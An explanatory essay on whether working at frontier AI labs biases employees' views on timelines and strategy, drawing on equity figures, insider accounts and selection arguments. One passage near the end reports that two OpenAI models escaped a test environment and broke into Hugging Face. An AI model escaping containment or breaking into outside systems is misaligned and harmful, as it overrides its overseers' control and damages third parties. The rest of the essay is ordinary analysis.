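# Does working at a frontier AI lab bias employees' views on AI timelines and strategy?

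## What the dispute is about

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general AI models. Some of their employees say that AI will do most AI research within a few years. Many experts elsewhere, including academic computer scientists, economists and professional forecasters, expect slower progress. Critics of the labs often attribute the difference to lab employees owning shares that gain value when AI succeeds and spending their days among colleagues who have similar expectations about the future. Defenders reply that employees see evidence that isn't yet public, or that they held their views before they joined a lab.

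The dispute concerns two kinds of belief, timelines and views on strategy. Timelines are a person's estimates of when AI will reach a stated level of capability, for example "an even chance by 2029 that an AI system can carry a research project from question to finished paper without help". Two people who give dates ten years apart for "human-level AI" may disagree mainly about what the phrase means. Strategy views are beliefs about whether to race, slow down or pause, how to regulate AI, whether to trust a given company, and whether to work inside or outside it. For example, on the day Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that "we will pace the training and deployment of AI systems" for as long as confidence in their safety requires, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

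An employee can be right about the pace of AI progress and still overestimate how careful her employer is. Errors about strategy are also harder to catch. A forecast for 2029 can be checked in 2029, but testing the belief that the world is safer with a careful company in the lead would require a comparison with a world we can't observe, in which that company stayed out.

### Bias as a claim about causes

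Bias here means a systematic push on belief in one direction that does not come from evidence. Calling an OpenAI researcher biased towards short timelines means claiming that she would expect AI to progress more slowly if she had the same evidence but worked at a university. Nobody can observe her in both jobs at once, so the claim needs indirect support, such as a comparison of people's beliefs before and after they joined a lab, or studies of professions in which researchers could vary the incentive.

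On this definition, a biased belief may be true. If AI does automate research by 2029, an employee who expected it because her colleagues did was right by luck but still biased. An unbiased belief may also be false. The word "systematic" excludes ordinary error, which occurs in both directions and tends to cancel out across a large group.

80,000 Hours, which advises people who want to do good through their careers, raised this worry in a career review on leading AI labs. Some experts it consulted thought that anyone who takes such a job should assume the environment will affect them psychologically. The danger, it wrote, is that "you change your mind without ever encountering an argument that you'd currently endorse". Its example is a person who comes to care much less about the safety of AI systems only because the people around her care less. 80,000 Hours thought the risk was smaller,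 but still worth weighing, at labs whose staff were growing more concerned about safety. Bias could push views in either direction, and its example runs opposite to the usual complaint about short timelines.

### Four routes to a difference of opinion

A group of employees can come to differ from outsiders by selection, by inside information, by social influence or by financial interest.

Selection creates a difference in views when people with certain beliefs are more likely to join or stay, even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose that 1,000 out of 10,000 machine learning graduates expect AI to automate research within five years, and that 40% of them apply to a lab, compared with 10% of the rest. The labs then receive 400 applications from this group and 900 from everyone else, so the group makes up 10% of the graduates but 31% of the applicants. Hiring can strengthen the effect. Fore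 (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee* that Anthropic has tried to favour candidates who are attracted more by the work than by the money. Departures can also strengthen it if people who lose faith in the project are more likely to leave.

Inside information is evidence that employees have before the public does. An employee may have used a model for months before its release, or may know that a training method has begun to fail. Her beliefs will then differ from an outsider's for a good reason, and the difference should shrink once the company releases the model or publishes the finding.

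Social influence is a change of belief caused by what colleagues think, approve of or repeat, beyond the evidence they pass on. A competent colleague's opinion counts as part of that evidence. Social influence becomes a problem when ten colleagues repeat a forecast they all took from one internal talk, and an employee treats it as ten separate judgments. It is also a problem when expressing doubts hurts her standing with colleagues, so that she stops voicing them and eventually stops having them.

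Financial interest affects beliefs through motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence in a way that favors a conclusion one has a stake in, usually without noticing. An employee whose savings depend on rapid progress might, without being dishonest, look for flaws in a disappointing test result but accept an encouraging one at first reading.

Under the causal definition, only social influence and financial interest are candidates for bias, because they can change an employee's beliefs without changing her evidence. An employee who already held her timelines when she joined would hold them at a university too. An employee with inside information might well have believed something else at a university, but only because she would have had less evidence, and a professor given the same evidence should change his view as well. Selection can still mislead an outsider who judges a view by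 how many employees hold it. If labs mostly hire people who already expect rapid progress, agreement among a thousand employees is weaker evidence than agreement among a thousand people drawn at random from the field.

The routes affect one another. When sceptics leave, the people who remain hear fewer objections, so selection strengthens social influence. Money can weaken selection by keeping sceptics in jobs they would otherwise quit.

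### How much money is at stake

Lab employees receive much of their pay as equity (shares in the employer or rights to shares), whose value rises and falls with the company's prospects. An option is a right to buy a share at a fixed exercise price. A restricted stock unit is a promise of a share once the employee meets certain conditions. Both usually vest, or become the employee's to keep, in stages over years of service. While a company is private, its employees can seldom sell their shares except in a tender offer, a sale the company arranges.

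Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after an initial public offering at $83 a share that raised $81.3 billion. At that price, the company was worth about $1.1 trillion based on shares already outstanding and about $1.5 trillion on a fully diluted basis, which includes rights to shares not yet issued, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

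In *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO*, Cameron (2026) reports from the company's filings that Anthropic employees held around 1.8 billion options, at an average exercise price of $2.91, and more than 1.1 billion other share awards. Fore values these awards at $232 billion, or roughly $44 million for each of some 5,300 employees. Spread evenly, they come to about 550,000 shares or rights to shares per person, so each one-dollar change in the share price moves the average holding by about $550,000. The shares last traded at $126 on 4 December, according to MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Shares Climb 4.1%*. The rise to that price added more than $20 million, on paper, to the average holding within about two weeks.

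An average of this kind is a poor guide to what an ordinary employee holds, because Anthropic did not disclose how the awards are divided among its staff. Hill, a marketplace for shares in private companies, estimates from a model that about 5,100 employees hold more than $1 million, about 2,800 hold more than $10 million and nearly 600 hold more than $100 million, according to Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall*. By that estimate, the median employee would hold somewhat more than $10 million, which may be well below the average. Sacra, a research firm, estimates that only about 2,800 current and former employees have at least $1 million, probably partly because it counted only vested equity before tax. Reuters could not verify either model, according to its report in The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*.

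The size of an employee's stake depends more on date of hire than on rank. Options that Anthropic granted in 2024 had an average exercise price of $1.30, so an employee with 100,000 of them had a gain of about $8.2 million at the offer price. If the share price halved, she would lose slightly more than half of that gain. Support staff have the same kind of stake. In a May 2024 job advertisement cited by The Business Times, Anthropic offered a salary of $140,000 to $190,000 for an assistant to manage calendars and expense claims, and described equity as "a major component of the total compensation".

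Most of this wealth is still in shares. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026) reports that Anthropic completed a tender offer of about $4.66 billion at $25.91 a share in April 2026. Anyone who kept their shares saw the price more than triple by November. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first trading day, and may sell up to another 35% after the company reports its 2026 results. An employee who had sold everything would have little left to lose if AI progress slowed, but few at Anthropic can have done that yet.

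Many also plan to give some of it away. Anthropic's seven founders have pledged 80% of their equity to philanthropic causes, and staff hired before 17 May 2024 can pledge up to half of their vested shares and receive a three-to-one match from the company. A pledge weakens the motive of personal gain, but the donor still has a stake in the company's success because the size of the gift depends on the share price. She may also care more about the cause than about what she would have bought for herself.

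OpenAI had not listed its shares by 1 December 2026 and has delayed its IPO to the first half of 2027. It is raising money at a target valuation of $1.25 trillion, below the minimum of $1.4 trillion it sought in September, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). Its employees still have large stakes. Stock pay averaged $1.5 million for each of roughly 4,000 employees in 2025, according to Wall Street Journal figures reported by Fortune (2026), although the chief executive, Sam Altman, held no equity. In October 2025 more than 600 current and former employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares, and about 75 of them reached the limit of $30 million per person, according to Augment's *OpenAI's $6.6B Tender* (2026). Mint's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion ahead of potential IPO* reports that the company bought back roughly $7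 billion more in 2026, at a valuation of $852 billion. Google DeepMind's staff hold shares in its parent company, Alphabet, which also depends on advertising and cloud computing, so their pay is tied less closely to AI.

Sums this large give employees a motive to believe in the company and to stay. Andrew Benson, the head of Hill, said very few people had left Anthropic and that staff understood what they might give up by leaving, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Makes 5,100 Staff Millionaires on Paper*. Low turnover fits the critics' account, but turnover would also be low if employees stayed because they believed in the work.

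### What employees believe and what they say

Outsiders mostly learn about employees' views from public statements, but an employee's stated belief (what she says in public) can differ from her held belief (what she thinks). Pay can change what she says without changing what she thinks. She may talk up the pace of progress because it helps the company recruit, or keep quiet about her doubts because she wants to keep her job. Neither is bias in the sense used here, which concerns held beliefs. Amodei's promise to pace training came in a message that Anthropic published on the day of its listing. It is good evidence of what he was willing to commit to in front of new shareholders, and weaker evidence of how he privately weighs caution against growth.

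Companies also filter speech directly through publication review, which requires employees to submit papers, and often essays, for approval before they appear. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for very capable AI, wrote when he left in October 2024 that some limits on publishing were reasonable in industry but that OpenAI's had become too much for him. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its review and introduced a six-month delay for generative AI papers it considered strategic. It is unclear how such reviews skew what the public sees, because reviewers may hold back awkward safety findings to protect the company's reputation or signs of rapid progress to protect its trade secrets.

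Kelsey Piper reported in Vox in May 2024 that departing OpenAI staff had to sign a non-disparagement agreement, which barred them from criticising the company for life and from mentioning that the ban existed. Those who refused risked losing their vested equity, which they had already earned. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the provision should not have been in its papers. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not enforce the non-disparagement terms, except where both sides had agreed to them, and that it was removing them from its standard exit papers. Anthropic said in July 2024 that it would not enforce the non-disparagement clauses it had put into some severance agreements.

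A company can have leverage over former staff even without such a clause. Fortune (2024) reported that in a late 2024 share sale, OpenAI let current employees sell up to $10 million each but assured former employees of only $2 million if many people wanted to sell. People who can sell only when the company arranges it have a reason to stay on good terms with it. A public listing weakens that reason, because former employees can sell to anyone once the sale restrictions lapse.

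These filters change how much a listener can learn from what employees say. The standard measure is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a piece of evidence if a claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. To update, the listener multiplies her prior odds on the claim by this ratio. Suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that AI will automate most AI research within five years, and a lab employee tells her that it will. If employees would say so with probability 0.8 when the claim is true and 0.2 when it is false, the ratio is 4, the odds become even, and her estimate rises to 50%. If pay, colleagues and company review would lead them to say so with probability 0.6 even when the claim is false, the ratio falls to 1.33 and her estimate rises to only 25%.

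The same reasoning applies to silence. Under OpenAI's old exit terms, former employees had the same reason to say nothing whether or not they had serious complaints, so a listener could infer very little from how few of them complained.

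## The case that labs distort what their employees believe

Current and former lab employees make the most detailed version of this case. They argue that ordinary office pressures, such as which projects get resources and whose objections are heard, gradually change what a sincere person thinks. They rarely accuse their colleagues of lying, or of believing whatever raises the share price.

### Pressures on safety researchers

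Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in 2026 that labs badly distort the thinking of their safety researchers, and that people should weigh this against joining one. Safety researchers try to make AI systems do what people intend and to prevent serious harm. Many of them joined a lab because they were worried about AI, so enthusiasm for the technology can't easily explain what they believe. If a lab can change their judgment, it can probably change other people's.

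Gao first argues that safety researchers have an incentive to choose projects that make models more capable or can go into a product. In an earlier comment on Kovarik's (2025) essay *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, he wrote that safety work at OpenAI gets a large boost if a researcher can argue that it will improve capabilities or prevent an embarrassing failure in the model the public is using now. He thought this probably explained why so much work uses the vocabulary of alignment, the problem of giving AI systems the right aims, when it is really about the current model's behaviour. The pressure seems to have grown. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, said that he had been fairly well insulated from commercial demands but that staying insulated now is probably harder, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*.

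A lab can influence what its employees work on without changing what they believe. A researcher can spend her week on product safety while thinking that other problems matter more, just as an academic can write the papers that journals want. Her beliefs become biased if she comes to think her work is the most important kind because it is the kind she does. When readers asked Gao for concrete examples, he listed tendencies but did not describe a particular person whose view had changed in this way.

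He also thinks lab researchers are reluctant to ask how a method that works today might fail later. For example, companies train models partly on human ratings of their answers, which works as long as the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. Once a model writes programs too long for anyone to check, raters may start to reward answers that only look right. A researcher whose team is getting good results from ratings gains little by working out when those results will stop. Even if nobody forbids the question, a team that gives no credit for asking it will mostly hear good news about its method.

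Gao also thinks lab researchers trust what they can see far more than abstract argument. He objects to how far they take this, since he thinks people outside the labs who worry about AI could use slightly more of the same attitude. Some of the disputed dangers would appear only in systems more capable than today's, so no experiment can yet show them directly. A researcher who trusts only experiments will therefore give them little weight, whether or not they are real.

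The most consequential belief on Gao's list is that it is good for the company to go faster and win. An engineer who believes this can see almost any task as a contribution to safety, because speeding up a training run helps the careful company stay ahead of the careless ones. Gao thinks Anthropic is especially prone to this, but he works for a competitor, so that remark deserves less weight than what he reports about OpenAI.

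Gao thinks researchers at a lab can easily justify any work as a tiny change to something very big. Suppose a product has 500 million users, and a small fix prevents one harmful answer a year for every 10,000 of them. The researcher can claim to prevent 50,000 harmful answers a year. A colleague with an ambitious idea that will probably fail has no such figure, even if success would matter far more.

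As evidence that something is wrong, Gao says that the typical lab employee often underpredicts both the progress of AI capabilities and alarming alignment failures. He does not think this is a coincidence. His claim runs against the popular complaint about labs, because it means that employees expect slower progress than actually occurs. Someone replied that plenty of people elsewhere had made the same mistake about capabilities. This is a good reply, because to show that labs cause the error, Gao would need to find that employees make it more often than similar people who work elsewhere.

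Another reader pointed out that lab employees could make the same criticism of the communities that worry most about AI, and that the answer might then depend on whose starting assumptions one shares. Gao partly agreed. He thinks those communities are closer to the truth but have their own distortions, roughly in the opposite direction, and he recommends spending time in both settings and trying to correct for the distortions of each.

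### What secrets do to the people who hold them

The last item on Gao's list is that employees overrate what they know from inside a lab and underrate work done elsewhere. In the discussion that followed, a reader quoted Daniel Ellsberg, the military analyst who in 1971 leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of American decision-making in Vietnam. In late 1968, Ellsberg had warned Henry Kissinger, the incoming national security adviser, about how access to highly classified intelligence would affect him.

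Ellsberg said that a newly cleared official soon forgets he ever lacked the information and starts to see everyone without it as a fool. It takes him two or three years to learn that the secret material leaves out a great deal, is often wrong and can mislead him as badly as a newspaper can. Until then, he finds it very hard to learn from anyone without a clearance, because he keeps wondering whether their advice would be the same if they knew what he knows. This is so tiring that he eventually stops listening. He also has to conceal what he knows, so he thinks mainly about what he wants the other person to believe. Ellsberg said he had seen this happen to his superiors, his colleagues and himself.

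Ellsberg thought he later saw it in Kissinger. In 1970, after the American invasion of Cambodia, he urged Kissinger to read the Pentagon Papers. Kissinger doubted he had much to learn from them, because policy-making had changed, and at one point he objected that the people they were discussing had lacked clearances.

Even accurate secrets can do this damage. An official who discounts everyone without a clearance will discount people who know far more than he does about Vietnamese politics, and cables and satellite photographs won't make up for what he misses.

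Gao said that Ellsberg's description matched his own experience, and that the vast majority of lab employees have been at a lab for less than two or three years. OpenAI's growth makes this plausible. Gao wrote in his comment on Kovarik's essay that the company had roughly doubled in size every year he had worked there. If a company doubles each year and nobody leaves, half of its staff have been there for less than a year and three quarters for less than two. On Ellsberg's timetable, most of them would not yet have learned how limited their inside knowledge is.

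The analogy holds for how people handle disagreement. An employee can dismiss an outsider's argument by telling himself that she would agree if she had seen the internal results. She can't answer an appeal to evidence she has never seen, and he never has to find a mistake in her argument, so he may not notice if it is sound.

The comparison fails in other respects. Governments can keep secrets for decades, but a lab reveals many of its secrets about capability when it releases a model. An employee who dismissed an outsider's forecast because of an unreleased model will then learn whether other people find the model as impressive as he did. He can also rerun a test he doubts, which Kissinger could not do with a report from a foreign capital. And outsiders use the released models every day, so they share much of the employee's evidence about what AI can do. Secrets about the company's own conduct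 are more like Ellsberg's. An employee may know how executives settled an argument over a launch, or what they promised a safety team, and the company may never publish either.

### People who left

Miles Brundage gave bias as one of his reasons for leaving OpenAI in October 2024, along with the company's limits on publishing. He had worked there for more than six years, and his last role was senior adviser on readiness for AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can). In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he wrote that it is difficult to be impartial about an organisation while working closely with its people every day, and that others are right to question policy ideas from an industry with money at stake. He had tried to be impartial but was sure there had been some bias. He also felt he had already told OpenAI's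 executives and board much of what he had to say about the gaps in their preparations.

His tone makes him more credible than an angry former employee. He still called OpenAI an exciting place for many kinds of work and thought that most people who could work there should. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other lab was ready for AGI, and that he did not think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial, which counts against the idea that people at the company can't accept unwelcome conclusions. Beebom's *OpenAI Exodus Continues* reports that when he left, he urged his colleagues to speak their minds and raise concerns inside the company. But he did not name any of his own beliefs that the company had changed. He wanted independence partly so that people would believe him, since policymakers often dismiss industry warnings about fast progress as hype.

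Brundage also had a strong sense that it was easier in industry to "feel the AGI", a phrase people at OpenAI use for sensing that very capable AI is really coming, as opposed to merely accepting an argument for it. He did not know exactly why, because there was no large gap between the models inside the labs and those that anyone could use. He said he had a few hypotheses to explore but did not list them.

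If the gap was as small as Brundage thought, secret models can't explain much of the difference. Social influence could explain it, and so could selection, if people who already had the feeling were more likely to apply to labs. Lab staff may also learn more from public models than a professor who tries one occasionally, because they spend hours a day using models on hard problems and see each version replace the last. Of these explanations, only social influence would be a bias. Brundage did not think the feeling was an illusion, because he believed that capabilities were improving very quickly and that public information was enough to justify urgency.

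The gap may also have widened since he wrote. OpenAI said in autumn 2026 that it holds back models when it needs to slow down, according to Mint's *No place to grow artificial minds*. While it holds a model back, its employees know something about AI capabilities that outsiders don't.

Others at OpenAI also ran into trouble over research. Before Brundage left, Sam Altman had criticised Helen Toner, then a member of OpenAI's board, for co-writing a safety paper that was implicitly critical of the company (Fortune, 2024). Press reports in 2025 also linked departures of OpenAI economists to the company's handling of their research. Tom Cunningham, an economist from its Economic Research team, which had been part of Brundage's group until his departure, now works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. His METR staff profile, *Tom Cunningham*, confirms the earlier job but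 gives no reason for the move, so the move alone is weak evidence.

Even a clear case of a company blocking a paper would mainly be evidence about what outsiders get to read, though blocking papers could also affect employees' beliefs indirectly. If economists stop studying a question because they expect never to publish the answer, their colleagues don't learn the answer either.

David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI publishes with its major launches, resigned in autumn 2026 after more than three years at the company. In an Atlantic essay quoted in Mint, he argued that people who have succeeded through extreme confidence lack the humility that powerful AI requires. He wrote that their approach to safety starts with "unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise". He thought he should have stayed and fought to change the company's thinking,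 but the pace of work made that nearly impossible, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken*. OpenAI replied that it was working with more outside evaluators and improving its monitoring of models during training.

Robinson's account suggests how a bias could arise without money or conformity. Engineers who have fixed many hard problems have good evidence that they can fix hard problems. They go wrong if they expect the same success on a problem where failure can't be reversed, because their past successes depended on being able to try again.

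### How responsible people could run an irresponsible company

Most lab employees are decent people who would not knowingly take part in something reckless, but Kovarik argues that a company can behave recklessly even if nearly every employee would prefer that it didn't. He imagines a company that must choose between a 10% chance of destroying the world, with no benefit to anyone, and the certain loss of 20% of its market share. Financially, the end of the world is no worse for the company than bankruptcy, since it is worth nothing in either case. If the company's value is proportional to its market share, the first option costs it 10% of that value on average and the second costs it 20%, so a company that followed only its financial interests would risk destroying the world.

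A lab could find willing staff without changing anybody's mind. Suppose the true risk is 10% and candidates' estimates are spread evenly between 0% and 20%, so they are right on average. If only those who put the risk below 4% take jobs at the lab, the average estimate among its employees is 2%. All of them are sincere, and each can see that their colleagues agree.

Kovarik describes other mechanisms that work on people who do see the danger. An employee may expect that if she objects, the company will replace her with someone who complies. She would then lose her job and change nothing, unless enough colleagues joined her. In a large company, recognising a risk may also require knowing three facts that are each known only to a different team. Kovarik thinks no executive needs to plan any of this, because companies that happen to have such arrangements tend to do better than their competitors.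 He presents the list as proof that such a company is possible and does not claim that it accurately describes any existing lab.

Gao, who worked at OpenAI when he replied, agreed that selective hiring is "very real". He said that many people who worry about human extinction refuse to join, and that people who care a lot often leave because of the stress. He doubted that separating teams from one another explains much about who worries. He also guessed that many senior people no longer work for money, and that very able people who care mainly about money quit after a few years.

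Gao claimed that the vast majority of people at OpenAI do not think of extinction from AGI as a serious possibility, and that probably a majority do not really take AGI seriously either. Another commenter asked how people who work together every day could disagree so deeply with their own leaders. Gao answered that for most people in the world "their job is just a job". He suggested that the average Amazon employee has no strong opinion about the future of delivery drones. In his view, people avoid projects they think are doomed and like fashionable ones, but they also care about their pay, their families and whether their colleagues are pleasant. He added that leaders find it hard to make employees believe anything in particular, especially in a fast-growing company where recruits from Google or Amazon bring their old culture and stick together.

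If Gao is right, most lab staff don't absorb a shared vision of the future, contrary to the common picture. Kovarik's conclusion still holds, since people who have no view about a risk won't resist it. But the claim about bias would then apply mainly to the minority who think a good deal about AGI, whose opinions outsiders are most likely to hear.

If people with strong views on safety avoid or leave a lab, any indifference among those who remain is partly a result of filtering. Daniel Kokotajlo, who quit OpenAI in April 2024, described such a filter to Fortune (2024). He said that about 30 people there had worked on the safety of AGI, and that only about 16 were left by August of that year. He thought the others had given up individually rather than coordinated their departures.

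Gao offered his figures as guesses, without survey data. Some employees clearly hold strong opinions. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) uses staff messages to describe internal politics at the company. However, an active minority could have made the president back down, so the episode is compatible with Gao's view of the majority.

Gao also thought that OpenAI does not really fire people for caring about extinction. He knew of one arguable case, which was complicated, and thought most of those who left did so because they felt sidelined or unhappy. A later dispute makes this harder to judge. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) reports that OpenAI parted with three researchers in October 2026 and said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. The three replied that working with outside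 safety groups was part of their jobs, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026). Whoever is right, colleagues who followed the dispute may now be more careful about talking to outside evaluators, and would then hear less from people who see the company differently.

### What insiders can't observe

Nearly all of these witnesses come from OpenAI, so they provide little evidence about Google DeepMind or Anthropic. Hearing from a handful of them should also hardly change anyone's estimate. If one in 200 people at any large company would say that its culture warps their colleagues' judgment, OpenAI, with roughly 4,000 employees, would have 20 such critics. Specific claims are stronger evidence. If Gao's description of how safety projects win resources were false, for example, hundreds of his colleagues could contradict it.

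People who leave a lab have their own reasons to think badly of it. Someone who has given up a well-paid job and a circle of friends will find the decision easier to live with if they believe the company had gone wrong. This does not apply to Gao, who still worked at OpenAI when he criticised it, although he was addressing readers who were likely to agree.

People can't reliably tell why they changed their minds. A new lab employee gets access to unreleased models, equity and new colleagues at about the same time. If she expects faster AI progress a year later, she will probably credit the models, while a critic will credit the equity or the colleagues. Neither can check by looking back, so separating the causes takes experiments rather than memoirs or resignation letters.

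### Why strategy is more exposed than timelines

The insiders disagree about which way lab work skews employees' timelines. Gao says that lab employees expect too little progress, while Brundage found it easier to feel that AGI was coming when he was among them. The complaints about strategy are more consistent, because they all describe beliefs that give employees a reason to carry on. Gao describes a belief that the company's success is good for the world, and Robinson describes confidence that its staff can solve problems as they come up.

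Giving up a belief about strategy can also disrupt an employee's life more than giving up one about timelines. Someone who moves her forecast for AGI from 2029 to 2035 may lose some hope of quick wealth, but she can keep doing the same job. Someone who concludes that her company is making the world more dangerous has to leave or find a reason to stay. Gao reports that people at OpenAI use the most readily available reason, which is that someone else would do the work if they didn't, and another company would continue if OpenAI stopped. The argument may be correct, but employees of any lab could use it, however reckless the lab is, so we learn little about someone's employer from the fact that she accepts it.

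Daily work also corrects employees' views on timelines more than their views on strategy, because an engineer who overrates a model will find out when it fails at a task she gives it.

A commenter on Kovarik's essay noticed that people at many different AI companies think their own company will use its power better than whichever company would take its place. They could all be right if each replacement would be a more careless newcomer. But if employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each believe that the world is best off with their own company in the lead, at most one of the three groups can be right, whichever lab is the most careful. Selection may explain some of the disagreement, since people tend to join the company they already trust most. If it explained all of it, the labs would not have changed anyone's mind, but at least two of the groups would still be mistaken about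 their employer.

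## The case that employees know more and believed it before they joined

Critics who allege bias have to show that working at a lab changed what its employees believe. Defenders answer that employees have seen evidence that outsiders have not, and that many held their views before they applied. They also point to employees who have spoken out or given up money, which people would be unlikely to do if they believed whatever paid best.

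### What a lab job lets people see

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimated in 2026 how much an outsider misses, in *How useful is the information you get*, by Buck and Anders. He compared taking a job at a frontier lab, where he would see what an employee normally sees, with staying outside but knowing in advance everything he would otherwise learn later. His median guess was that, as someone trying to make AI go well, he would value the two equally if he could see 2.5 months ahead.

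Shlegeris was not very sure of this figure and wished someone would do a proper survey. The lab employees he had asked gave a similar median answer. He talks to lab researchers all the time and hears rumours that never reach most academics, so a professor without those contacts would be further behind than he is.

He reached his figure by considering safety work, model capabilities and training methods separately. He thinks employees' most important advantage is in safety work. They know far more than outsiders about how their company trains its current models to behave well, what tends to go wrong and how staff deal with it. For example, labs have published very little about how they do character training, which shapes a model's personality and values. Employees can also watch how their managers react to signs that a model has the wrong aims. Some employees he knows have moderately changed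 their views on how dangerous such models are because of what they learned inside, while others say it made little difference.

Shlegeris ranks early knowledge of capabilities second. OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 (the first and largest stage of its training) about seven months before releasing it, so its staff had evidence of a leap in ability before outsiders did. It also kept o1, an early model that reasons at length before answering, secret for about ten months, until September 2024. By 2026, Shlegeris thought such long leads had become rare, because competition pushes companies to release models soon after testing them. Employees can also misjudge AI developments. The success of ChatGPT seems to have surprised even the people who built it, and DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model, was much better than most people at American labs seem to have expected.

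Shlegeris considers secrets about training methods the least important, with a few exceptions. People at Anthropic and OpenAI knew the Chinchilla scaling laws before DeepMind published them. These laws describe how to divide a fixed amount of computing between a larger model and more training data, and they would have helped outsiders predict AI progress. He also thinks OpenAI's staff learned well before outsiders that scaling up reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on long tasks would not be enough for massive gains. Inside information like this can lengthen timelines as well as shorten them, because an employee who knew it had reason to expect slower progress than an outsider who still had high hopes for the method.

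Even a well-placed employee learns about rival labs mostly from rumours, as outsiders do, and her own company may keep some projects from her. Shlegeris guesses that a technical employee closes more than half of the knowledge gap between an outsider like him and the company's chief executive.

He expected the advantage to shrink in the near term, as competition forced faster releases, and then perhaps to become much larger. If one company pulled far ahead because its AI was speeding up its research, it could keep its best model for internal use without fear of losing customers to a rival. Less gossip might reach outsiders too. Progress would also be much faster, so an outsider who was two months behind would miss more than they do now.

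OpenAI has withheld at least one stronger model from the public. In July 2026 it disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that one of them was a research prototype, more capable than the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol, that OpenAI never intended to release. Outsiders might not have heard of it if it hadn't escaped.

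### A short lead and a long gap

A lead of 2.5 months can't by itself explain a disagreement of many years. Suppose lab employees expect AI to automate most research by 2030 and professors expect this by 2040. Suppose too that a typical year of AI news leads the professors to move their date two years earlier. Seeing 2.5 months of that news in advance would move it about five months earlier, which leaves more than nine and a half years of the gap unexplained.

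A single important secret could matter more than this average suggests. An employee who discovered that her company's models had begun to run whole research projects without help might take years off her forecast. But the professors should make the same change when the news came out. For secrets to sustain a ten-year gap, labs would need to keep finding evidence this important, and outsiders would need to keep making large jumps in the same direction as they learned of it. Outsiders who noticed that pattern should move their forecasts before the next announcement.

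So if employees' timelines rest on good evidence, most of it must already be public. Employees who say they have seen progress first-hand may mostly be describing their experience using tools that anyone can buy. This makes the disagreement easier to settle, because both sides can examine the same evidence.

Shlegeris's figure doesn't apply directly to timelines, because he was estimating how useful the information would be for making AI go well, and he gave most weight to knowledge about safety. The figure may also understate what employees know about strategy, because an employee can have good private reasons to trust or distrust her managers that outsiders won't learn however long they wait. But she has such reasons only for her own company. If she compares managers she sees every week with rivals she knows through gossip, she may trust her own company more than she should.

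### Beliefs that came before the job

Selection can produce a large difference between lab employees' views and those of the field, even if nobody gains inside information or changes their mind. Suppose that 200 out of 1,000 researchers expect fast AI progress, and that 20% of them join a lab, compared with 5% of the other 800. The labs gain 40 people from each group, so half of their new staff expect fast progress, compared with a fifth of the field.

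A factor of four is plausible. Someone who expects AI to transform the economy within five years will probably see a lab as the most interesting place to work, while someone who thinks the technology has stalled has less reason to apply. The first person will also value the shares in a job offer more highly. Equity can therefore help fill a company with optimists without changing anyone's beliefs.

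Selection becomes a less convincing explanation as the share of believers at a lab grows. The odds among new staff are the odds in the field multiplied by the ratio of the two joining rates. In the example, odds of 1 to 4 multiplied by four give even odds. For 80% of new staff to expect fast progress, the ratio would have to be sixteen. Departures could explain some of the difference. If a lab hired 40 believers and 40 others, and 10% of the believers and 40% of the others later left, 36 believers and 24 others would remain, raising the share of believers from 50% to 60%. Near-unanimity would still require either extreme differences in who joins and leaves or some people to change their minds after they arrived.

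Some prominent people held their views before they worked at a frontier lab. Shane Legg wrote on his blog in December 2009 that he expected roughly human-level AI around 2028. He co-founded DeepMind the following year, so he can't have got the forecast from a frontier lab's secrets or from his colleagues at DeepMind. He was still giving about the same date in 2023.

Daniel Kokotajlo expected rapid AI progress before he worked at a lab, and he still expected it after he left. In August 2021 he published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story of such progress. He joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022, according to TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo* (2024), and left in 2024. He then founded the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AGI may arrive within a few years. Working at OpenAI may have changed the details of his forecast, but it didn't give him the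 expectation of fast progress.

Researchers who worry about AI have similar histories. Jan Leike has worked on alignment at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Before joining DeepMind, he spent six months at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied threats to humanity's survival.

These cases are a poor sample of lab staff. We know what Legg and Kokotajlo thought because they wrote about advanced AI when few people did, and people like that were likely to end up at a lab. An engineer who moved from an online retailer to OpenAI in 2025 probably left no earlier forecast. Some employees also say they changed their minds on the job. Stephanie Chan, a research scientist at Google, wrote in July 2026 that after a decade in AI she was still surprised every few months by the speed of progress, however often she updated her predictions. Selection alone can't explain her account, but it is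 consistent with her learning from evidence.

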